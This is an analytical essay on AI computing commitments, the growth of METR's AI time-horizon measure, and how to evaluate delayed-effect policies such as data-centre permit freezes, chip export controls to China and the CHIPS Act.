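Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. It has promised to spend about thirteen times that annual figure, partly on sites that haven't opened. If Anthropic ordered one tenfold increase at a time and waited to see what it earned before ordering the next, it would not have signed these contracts, and its suppliers and lenders would not have agreed to them.

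The $70.7 billion that Anthropic has committed to pay over the next year is also large compared with the 2025 forecast. If OpenAI's spending of $13 billion a year had kept growing 2.2 times annually, it would reach about $52 billion by spring 2027, the middle of Anthropic's twelve months. On the slower path to 2035, it would reach about $27 billion. Anthropic is a different company and has grown unusually fast, so its payments don't measure OpenAI's spending, but the biggest buyers of computing had not begun to limit their spending.

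A milder version of the argument still holds. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of the November 2 total depends on conditions or can be terminated. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due in the first twelve months, so nearly all the near-term spending is firm, while about a quarter of the later spending isn't. Some suppliers still have to find financing, sites and permits. In effect, Anthropic reserved a place in the queue and left part of the decision for later, as a cautious investor facing long lead times would.

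The contracts also don't guarantee continued growth. If yearly payments began at $70.7 billion and grew 2.2-fold each year, Anthropic would spend about $1.7 trillion by the end of 2030. It has committed about a quarter of that, which corresponds to growth of only 25 percent a year. It will surely sign more contracts, but how many depends on AI revenue in the meantime. Edelman and Ho's strict rule, which was wrong about 2026, could therefore still hold in 2028.

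### Capabilities sped up instead

In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025.

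A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach one month around September 2027. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, it would reach one month in mid-2028, before the 2029 date that Whitfill and colleagues forecast without any slowdown. Their 2033 forecast would be right only if each doubling took about two and a half years from now on.

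The level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true horizon were 12 hours instead of 27, the forecast date for month-long tasks would move back to about January 2028 at the current pace, or to early 2029 at the old pace, which is close to the original trend.

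A change of task set can also mislead anyone who scores a forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her prediction much too conservative. METR measured November's 27-hour horizon on harder tasks, so its closeness to her first forecast doesn't show that the forecast was right and her correction wrong. The same problem affects growth rates. Going from about five hours in late 2025 to 27 hours a year later implies a doubling every five months. This differs from 3.6 months because the figures come from different tasks, though both rates are faster than a doubling every seven months.

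Another possible source of error is that the same proportional increase in task length may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This conflicts with the constant γ used by Whitfill and colleagues, which implies that a tenfold increase is equally hard at any length. It doesn't explain away the recent speed-up, though, because horizons had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

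The speed-up may be narrow. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. An AI could pass the one-month mark on METR's tasks in 2027 and still be far from doing a month of ordinary research unaided. That limits what the milestone means, but Whitfill and colleagues forecast METR's measure, so it is the right one for scoring their forecast.

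### Is progress still proportional to computing?

If the horizon grows in proportion to research computing, it can grow tenfold a year instead of 3.3 times only if growth in research computing speeds up by almost as much. There is no sign of that, since the world's AI computing only tripled in 2025. Companies can move computing from customers to research, but if a developer raised research's share from 50 to 75 percent in a year, its research computing would grow 5 times instead of 3.3, and only for that year. The leading developers also can't all outgrow the world total for long.

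Something else must have increased progress per unit of computing. One candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers began by using little computing for it, so they could expand it much faster than their total computing. This extra growth fades once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total.

The other candidate is AI doing the research, which Whitfill and colleagues had assumed makes no difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By this account, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought research done by AI probably accounted for most of the increase, and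 it saw no bottleneck ahead. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from it that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computing. This rules out the strongest claims that computing is the only limit, including the strict version of Whitfill and colleagues' assumption. A shortage could still slow research later, and some new algorithms may only work, or only be found, at larger scales of training.

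The appendix shows how much this matters. Suppose research computing grows 3.3 times a year, and the research workforce, counting AI as well as people, grows much faster than 1.6 times. To cut the doubling time from seven months to 3.6, the effective workforce would have to grow about 25 times a year. That is a lot, and some of the speed-up probably has other causes. If the growth of computing then halved, the doubling time would rise to 4.6 months. Under strict proportionality, with a higher constant to match the recent trend, it would rise to 7.2 months.

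| If the growth of computing halved now | Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, for comparison | 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| AI labour explains the speed-up | 4.6 months | Late 2027 |
| Strict proportionality with a higher constant | 7.2 months | Mid-2028 |

Either way the delay is less than a year, compared with the four years that Whitfill and colleagues estimated. A slowdown causes a shorter delay when AI is already close to the milestone and progressing quickly. If growth in computing slows only in 2028, as OpenAI projected, AI on the current trend will pass the one-month mark before the slowdown begins. The slowdown would instead delay longer tasks. AI would become able to do tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours, in late 2028 without a slowdown and in mid-2029 if its progress slowed in strict proportion to growth in computing.

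Those dates come from extending the trend far beyond any task that METR has tested, and horizons are getting harder to measure as tasks grow longer. A fairer test of proportionality would compare developers over the same months. If one developer's research computing doubles in a year while another's grows fivefold, and both use AI researchers of similar quality, then under strict proportionality the second developer's horizon should grow more than twice as fast. This test would require developers to publish how much computing they use for research, and most don't.

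## Judging policies whose effects arrive years later

A permit freeze, an export rule or a factory subsidy affects an early step in the supply chain, and the amount of computing people can use changes only after the later steps. Evaluators who check the results too soon will see no change and may conclude that the policy failed. If they wait five years, they will see a lot of change, but much of it will have other causes.

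### A procedure

An evaluator can guard against both mistakes by working in a fixed order:

1. Find the step where the policy enters the chain.
2. Write down the earliest date an effect could show, and the date by which most of it should have shown.
3. Name the indicator that should move first.
4. State what would have happened without the policy.
5. Only then read the data.

It is easy to misjudge which part of a project a policy will speed up. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permits for infrastructure. Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, points out that data centres typically don't need federal permits, so the law mostly leaves their approval to states and towns. It could still help data centres by speeding up power plants, but that benefit would arrive later.

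The earliest date a policy's effect could appear should be based on the fastest projects on record, and the date by which it should be clear on typical or slow ones. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a major American data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had power for its first phase after 13 months. If a state stopped approving projects today, data centre openings could start to fall in 13 months, and the fall should be clear after about two years.

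### A halt that seems to do nothing

Suppose a government bans new data-centre projects from today but lets builders finish the ones they have started. Each site takes two years to build, and installed computing has been growing 2.5 times a year. Everything due to open in the next two years is already under construction, so installed computing grows by

2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times

before the halt shows. An evaluator who looked after one year would find that computing had grown 2.5 times, exactly as it did the year before. Construction starts would have dropped to zero on the first day, so they are the indicator to watch.

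The figure of 6.25 assumes that every site takes exactly two years to complete, the halt comes as a surprise, and builders don't enlarge the sites they have already begun. It also assumes that owners don't replace the chips in existing sites or switch any off. The table replaces the fixed two years with a three-stage delay that has the same average. Installed computing starts at 1.

| Years after the halt | No halt | Every site takes two years | Build times vary around two years |
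|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 3.8 |

When build times vary, computing is more than a tenth below its old path after one year, and it levels off at 4.2 instead of 6.25. Fewer sites are under construction when the halt begins because the quick ones have already opened. Real build times probably fall between the two columns, since no large site opens within weeks of its start. If every site were as quick as Abilene's first phase, computing would grow only 2.7 times before levelling off.

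Computing capacity would keep growing after the last site opened if owners replaced old chips with newer ones. If computation per unit of energy doubles every three years, as DNV reports, owners who kept installing the newest chips could add up to about 26 percent a year without using more power. The halt would still be obvious, because growth would have fallen from 150 percent a year to about 26 percent at most.

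Advance warning weakens the halt. If developers have time to bring forward six months of starts, computing eventually reaches almost ten times (2.5^2.5) its level on the day the halt begins.

The wording of a ban can matter more than any of this. Under the bill text published by the Office of Senator Sanders, construction or upgrading of AI data centres could not "commence or proceed" until Congress passed further laws. That would stop half-built sites and chip upgrades as well as new projects, so American computing capacity would stop growing almost at once instead of first growing sixfold. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Representative Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), a press release, mentions only new construction and expansion. A forecaster who relied on it could easily model the wrong policy.

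### The permit freezes of 2026

No national ban had passed by early December 2026, but two states and several hundred local governments had frozen some kind of approval. The dates in the table are based on 13 months from approval to opening for the fastest sites and 24 months for typical ones.

| Policy | What it stops | Term | First possible fall in openings | Clear fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York executive order | State environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | One year from July 14, 2026 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
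| Texas grid audit | New connections to the grid | August 3 to mid-November 2026 | September 2027 | August 2028 |
| Texas permit pause | Approval of environmental permits | September 21 to mid-November 2026 | October 2027 | September 2028 |

The law firm Linklaters describes New York's order as the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres. Maine's legislature had earlier passed a moratorium on sites above 20 megawatts, to last until November 2027. But the governor vetoed it in April because it did not exempt a project under way at a former paper mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research centre in New York. The bill never became law, so it would be a mistake to count Maine among the states with a moratorium when studying the effects of these policies.

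In New York the first indicator is the number of state permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more, which should be zero until July 2027. A second is the number of applications for sites just under 50 megawatts, because developers in New Mexico split a gas plant in two to stay below a similar limit. The number of sites opening may never fall much, because the freeze delays only sites whose other inputs would be ready before the delayed permit. If a site's permit normally takes 6 months and its grid connection takes 48, a one-year freeze means the permit takes 18 months, but the site still opens in month 48.

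The Texas freeze looked severe when it began. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) announced that no data-centre project could move forward until state officials had audited every project in the queue, which had by then reached about 474 gigawatts. Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, power and water sources, effects on neighbours, and owners. Linklaters notes that the order didn't apply to data centres already in operation.

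ERCOT paused its Batch Zero study the same day. It later said it expected to finish the audit in December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. But the state's utility commission let ERCOT keep processing projects during the audit, as the law firm Pillsbury told its clients. If a project's study continues during a freeze, the project is delayed by less than the length of the freeze.

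The same doubt applies to the second Texas freeze. On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt all permits that data centres had applied for. Baddour (2026) reports in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* that two campaign groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, counted 35 agency actions on data-centre projects in the following weeks. The agency fast-tracked or assigned engineers to 14 permits, approved stormwater coverage for 11 sites, certified emissions estimates for 7 and issued public notices for 3.

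Abbott's office replied that the pause covered approvals, not processing, and that the agency had approved no permits. The 11 stormwater approvals seem to contradict this, unless they count as routine registrations. Either way, the agency kept processing paperwork, which is early evidence that this freeze will have little effect on openings in 2028.

Both freezes ended within four months. Foxhall (2026) reported in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* that the agency had resumed reviewing permits by November 17. Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) adds that ERCOT had finished its audit but hadn't published the full findings, and that the agency had already issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. The grid audit alone could therefore have caused a delay of at most about three and a half months.

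That makes it possible to start scoring a forecast from August. Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that BloombergNEF warned the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion. This is about $30 million per 100 megawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the cost of a three-month delay at about $178 million for a data centre of that size, nearly six times as much. BloombergNEF may have counted fewer kinds of cost, or expected many of the projects to lose only a few weeks. The number of gigawatts is hard to score without knowing the length of the delay, and a delay costs nothing if no one would have built the project anyway.

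Local moratoria are much more numerous. Hunter reports that by early November, researchers at the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 in force across 45 states, most often lasting one year. In a typical case, Edmond, Oklahoma, won't accept rezoning or building-permit applications for data centres until June 30, 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

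SemiAnalysis checked each project planned in areas with data center moratoriums and concluded that the bans have little effect. It expected them to delay only three projects, totaling 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned there, as Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported in October. Most of the bans did not cover the project's site or the permit it needed, or came at the wrong time to affect it. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to open nationwide in 2027, so the delayed projects equal about 6 percent of the capacity expected to open that year.

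This is probably right for 2027, and the timing of approvals means it would be right even if the bans were very effective. Of the moratoria that the Virginia researchers reviewed, local governments passed 196 in June, July and August 2026. A site that opens in 2027 usually had its approvals before then. Zoning also comes before the 24 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues measure, so the effect of a typical zoning ban would appear after the middle of 2028. A count of planned projects also can't include the ones that developers dropped before announcing them.

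The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without the moratoria. Developers were going to miss many of their announced dates anyway, so a 6 percent effect would not be visible in the national total. An evaluator would do better to compare places with moratoria to similar places without them.

Comparing a county that has a ban with a neighbour that doesn't can overstate the ban's effect on national capacity. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may respond to a ban by moving to a neighbouring state with weaker rules. If a 100-megawatt project moves across the county line, one county loses 100 megawatts and the other gains 100, so the comparison shows a difference of 200 megawatts even though the national total hasn't changed. Projects could also move between countries. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' Carnegie model, an extra year of delay moves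 the United States from second to fifth among ten countries for the returns a data centre earns.

### Effects that come before the rule

Some effects arrive early because people act on what they expect. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January 2027. Developers therefore have a strong reason to get permits before then. If they do, comparing December's permits with February's will overstate the moratorium's effect, because some permits that would have been issued in February will have been issued in December instead.

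Stockpiling causes the same problem for trade rules. Suppose a company needs 10,000 new chips a month and imports them all. Its supplier's government announces that in six months it will cap exports to the company at 5,000 a month. The company imports 20,000 a month until the cap begins and stores the extra 60,000. It can then draw 5,000 a month from storage and keep installing 10,000 a month for the first year of the cap.

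An evaluator relying on the import figures would misjudge the cap's effect in this case. The company's imports fell by two-thirds, from 180,000 chips in the year before the cap to 60,000 in the year after, but the lasting cut is only a half. The number of chips it installed didn't fall at all in the year after the cap.

Fast growth uses up a stockpile quickly. If a developer holds three times as many chips as it needs today, and its needs grow 2.5 times a year, the chips are enough for

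ln 3 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.2 years,

or about 14 months. A tenfold stockpile lasts about two and a half years. In an industry growing 20 percent a year, the threefold stockpile would last six years.

Chip-making machines are easier to stockpile because they stay useful for much longer. ASML reported that China's share of its machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, as new Dutch licence rules were coming into force. ASML attributed much of the rise to old Chinese orders that it could fill because other customers had postponed theirs. But buyers who expected to lose access also had a strong reason to take delivery.

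### Export controls and China's computing

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and it has changed the rules several times since. The chip rules affect purchases of new chips, so they should reduce China's share of new computing within months, though chips already in China keep running. The tool rules act earlier in the supply chain, on the construction of fabs, so they take years to affect Chinese chip output.

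Many people took DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, as proof that the controls had failed. Graylin makes the broader case in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Estimates cited there show that the best Chinese models were once 12 to 14 months behind the best American ones. By the spring of 2026, the gap had shrunk to two or three months, while Washington kept tightening the rules. That April, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese.

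AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the usual reply about timing. It argues that DeepSeek succeeded because it bought many chips just before export controls took hold, and that such successes would become harder.

That reply is only half right about R1. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the October 2022 rules, and the United States didn't ban it until October 2023. R1 is therefore weak evidence about the 2023 rules, which had been in force for only 15 months when it was released. It is fair evidence against the 2022 rules, because they allowed the sale of a powerful chip, and that gap had nothing to do with delay.

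The timing reply is also mostly out of date. At the growth rate used above, even a tenfold stockpile from October 2023 would have run short by about April 2026. Chinese models were still close behind that spring, so their developers must have had other advantages. They may have obtained newer chips through smuggling or looser rules, used their computing more efficiently, or trained on the outputs of American models. Graylin doubts that copying explains much, since researchers in China now publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers.

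The controls should have affected China's computing capacity first, and the evidence for them is stronger there. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 10 percent of the world's AI computing has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. If Colossus 2 has reached its expected 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 77,000, fewer than the first Colossus had when it opened in 2024, which would put China more than two years behind judging by that site alone.

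How much of the gap comes from the controls is less certain. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025 and paid around 60 percent more for the same computing than they would have without the controls. That gives them

1 ÷ (4 × 1.6) = 16 percent

of the American amount, close to the 14 percent that Epoch AI's shares imply (10 ÷ 72). Without the extra cost they would have had 25 percent. On these figures the higher price took away more than a third of the computing that Chinese companies could have bought, but most of the gap came from lower spending.

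The controls may have lowered that spending too, since companies can't buy chips that no one will sell them. But some of the shortfall is Beijing's choice. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it, and Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that Nvidia had sold none. Attributing all of China's missing chips to American rules would therefore overstate what the rules achieved.

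The controls have therefore probably limited China's computing power, but they have so far barely affected the quality of Chinese models, which their supporters care about most. One explanation is that computing matters less for catching up than for leading, because followers can learn from published research. Another is that the effect is still to come. If China's share of computing stays near 10 percent and its best models are still two or three months behind in 2028, the second explanation will be very hard to defend.

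A separate argument against the controls is that they will strengthen China later. Graylin accepts that the restrictions on tools affected Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, in the near term, but argues that they also sped up the development of Chinese alternatives, which are still one or two generations behind. AI Futures Project instead expects stricter rules to slow China's progress. It forecasts significant numbers of home-made Chinese chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and independence only in the late 2030s if the United States enforces the rules well and extends them to key equipment and parts.

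| Claim | Indicator | Fair date to judge | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls limit China's computing | China's share of new AI chips | From 2023 | About 10 percent since 2022 |
| Controls hold back Chinese models | Months behind the best American models | From about 2026, once old chips are too few | Two to three months in the spring |
| Controls speed up Chinese chipmaking | Output and quality of Chinese-made AI chips | Early 2030s | One or two generations behind |

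To test whether export controls sped up the growth of China's chip suppliers, researchers could compare products that China can no longer import with similar ones that it still can. If Chinese suppliers gain market share much faster in the products China can no longer import, the controls probably sped up their growth. Rising Chinese output alone won't settle the question, because China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before 2022.

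Both sides could also be right about their own dates, with less Chinese computing until about 2030 and more afterwards. Whether that would be a success depends on when AI matters most. AI Futures Project expects the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028, but accepts that China will be in a strong position if that period comes in the 2030s.

### What the CHIPS Act could show, and when

The CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, offered $39 billion for building and equipping American chip factories and a 25 percent tax credit for investment in them. These incentives affect chip supply through companies' decisions to build factories. A company that broke ground the day Biden signed the act and built at the average American pace of the 2010s would have started production in February 2025.

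In 2024, then, evaluators could not yet judge the Act by the number of chips coming out of subsidised fabs, but they could fairly judge earlier steps. Construction had responded strongly. The US Treasury found in June 2023 that spending on building computer and electronics factories had nearly quadrupled since the start of 2022. The grants were slow, with the first final award coming only in September 2024 and TSMC's $6.6 billion following in November. It was fair to criticise those two years of paperwork at the time, and construction delays do not excuse them.

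By 2024, it was already hard to tell what would have happened without the CHIPS Act. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began building it in 2021, before the Act passed, so the fact that production started in late 2024 doesn't show that the Act worked. But TSMC's 2020 announcement also mentioned an understanding that the federal government would support the project, so part of the Act's effect may have come before it passed, through TSMC's expectation of support.

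Four months after the Act became law, TSMC said it had started building its second Arizona fab, which was then due in 2026. As of late 2026, it is due in 2027. Intel said in early 2022 that its first Ohio fab would open in 2025, and three years later it moved the date to 2030 or 2031. Both projects have clearly missed their early timetables, but it is harder to say how much investment the Act caused, because TSMC's largest American pledge, an extra $100 billion in March 2025, came after President Trump had threatened tariffs on imported chips.

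The Biden administration's goal was for the United States to make about a fifth of the world's leading-edge processors by 2030, so a low share in 2026 doesn't yet mean the policy has failed. The tax credit, as enacted, covered only projects whose construction began before the end of 2026, which gives companies a reason to start projects in 2026 that they might otherwise have started in 2027. If fewer projects start in 2027, that would partly be because companies started early to meet the deadline.

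The Act's effect on the price of AI depends partly on whether it adds to the world's supply of chips. A fab in Arizona does so only if the company wouldn't have built it somewhere else. If the subsidy moved a fab from Taiwan to the United States, then going by Exyte's figures, its chips will arrive about a year and a half later than they would have. That delay could be worth accepting for a supply less dependent on Taiwan, but it means the Act might achieve its main purpose and still make AI chips slightly scarcer for a while.

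### "The effect is only delayed"

Delayed effects give supporters of any policy a convenient excuse. They can credit the policy if the numbers improve and say the effect is still coming if they don't. No result could contradict this argument, so it isn't worth much, and people defending chip controls, permit freezes and subsidies all have reasons to make it.

The reply is to fix the dates and indicators in advance. A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose an evaluator thinks a policy has an even chance of working, and that the indicator won't move unless it does. At an early date, a working policy has only a 10 percent chance of having moved the indicator. If nothing has happened by then, the chance that the policy works is

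0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47 percent,

hardly lower than before. At a later date, when a working policy has a 90 percent chance of having moved the indicator, the same silence cuts the chance to 9 percent. "Too early to tell" is a good answer on the first date and a bad one on the second, and an evaluator who wrote down both dates can't mix them up.

A supporter can still cheat by choosing a very late date. Records of past projects limit this, because someone who says a permit freeze needs six years to affect data centre openings has to explain why typical data centres take two. New evidence can justify moving the date, as when a transformer shortage slows every project in the country, including those the policy doesn't affect. Moving the date is an excuse if the supporter does it only after the indicator has failed to respond, and only for the policy in question.

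Analysts can often judge a policy before its final effects arrive, because those effects depend on earlier steps that can be observed now. If the first step hasn't changed, the later effect won't follow. For a halt on data centres to reduce computing in two years, construction starts must already have fallen. For New York's permit freeze to reduce openings in 2028, the state can't be issuing permits for large sites in 2026.

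Some evaluations will be inconclusive even with dates and indicators. If the local moratoria reduce American openings by 2 percent in 2028, the drop won't be detectable in the national total, because forecasts of that total are routinely off by more than 2 percent. In such a case, the evaluator should say before 2028 that the total can't settle the question, so that neither side can cite it as evidence afterwards.
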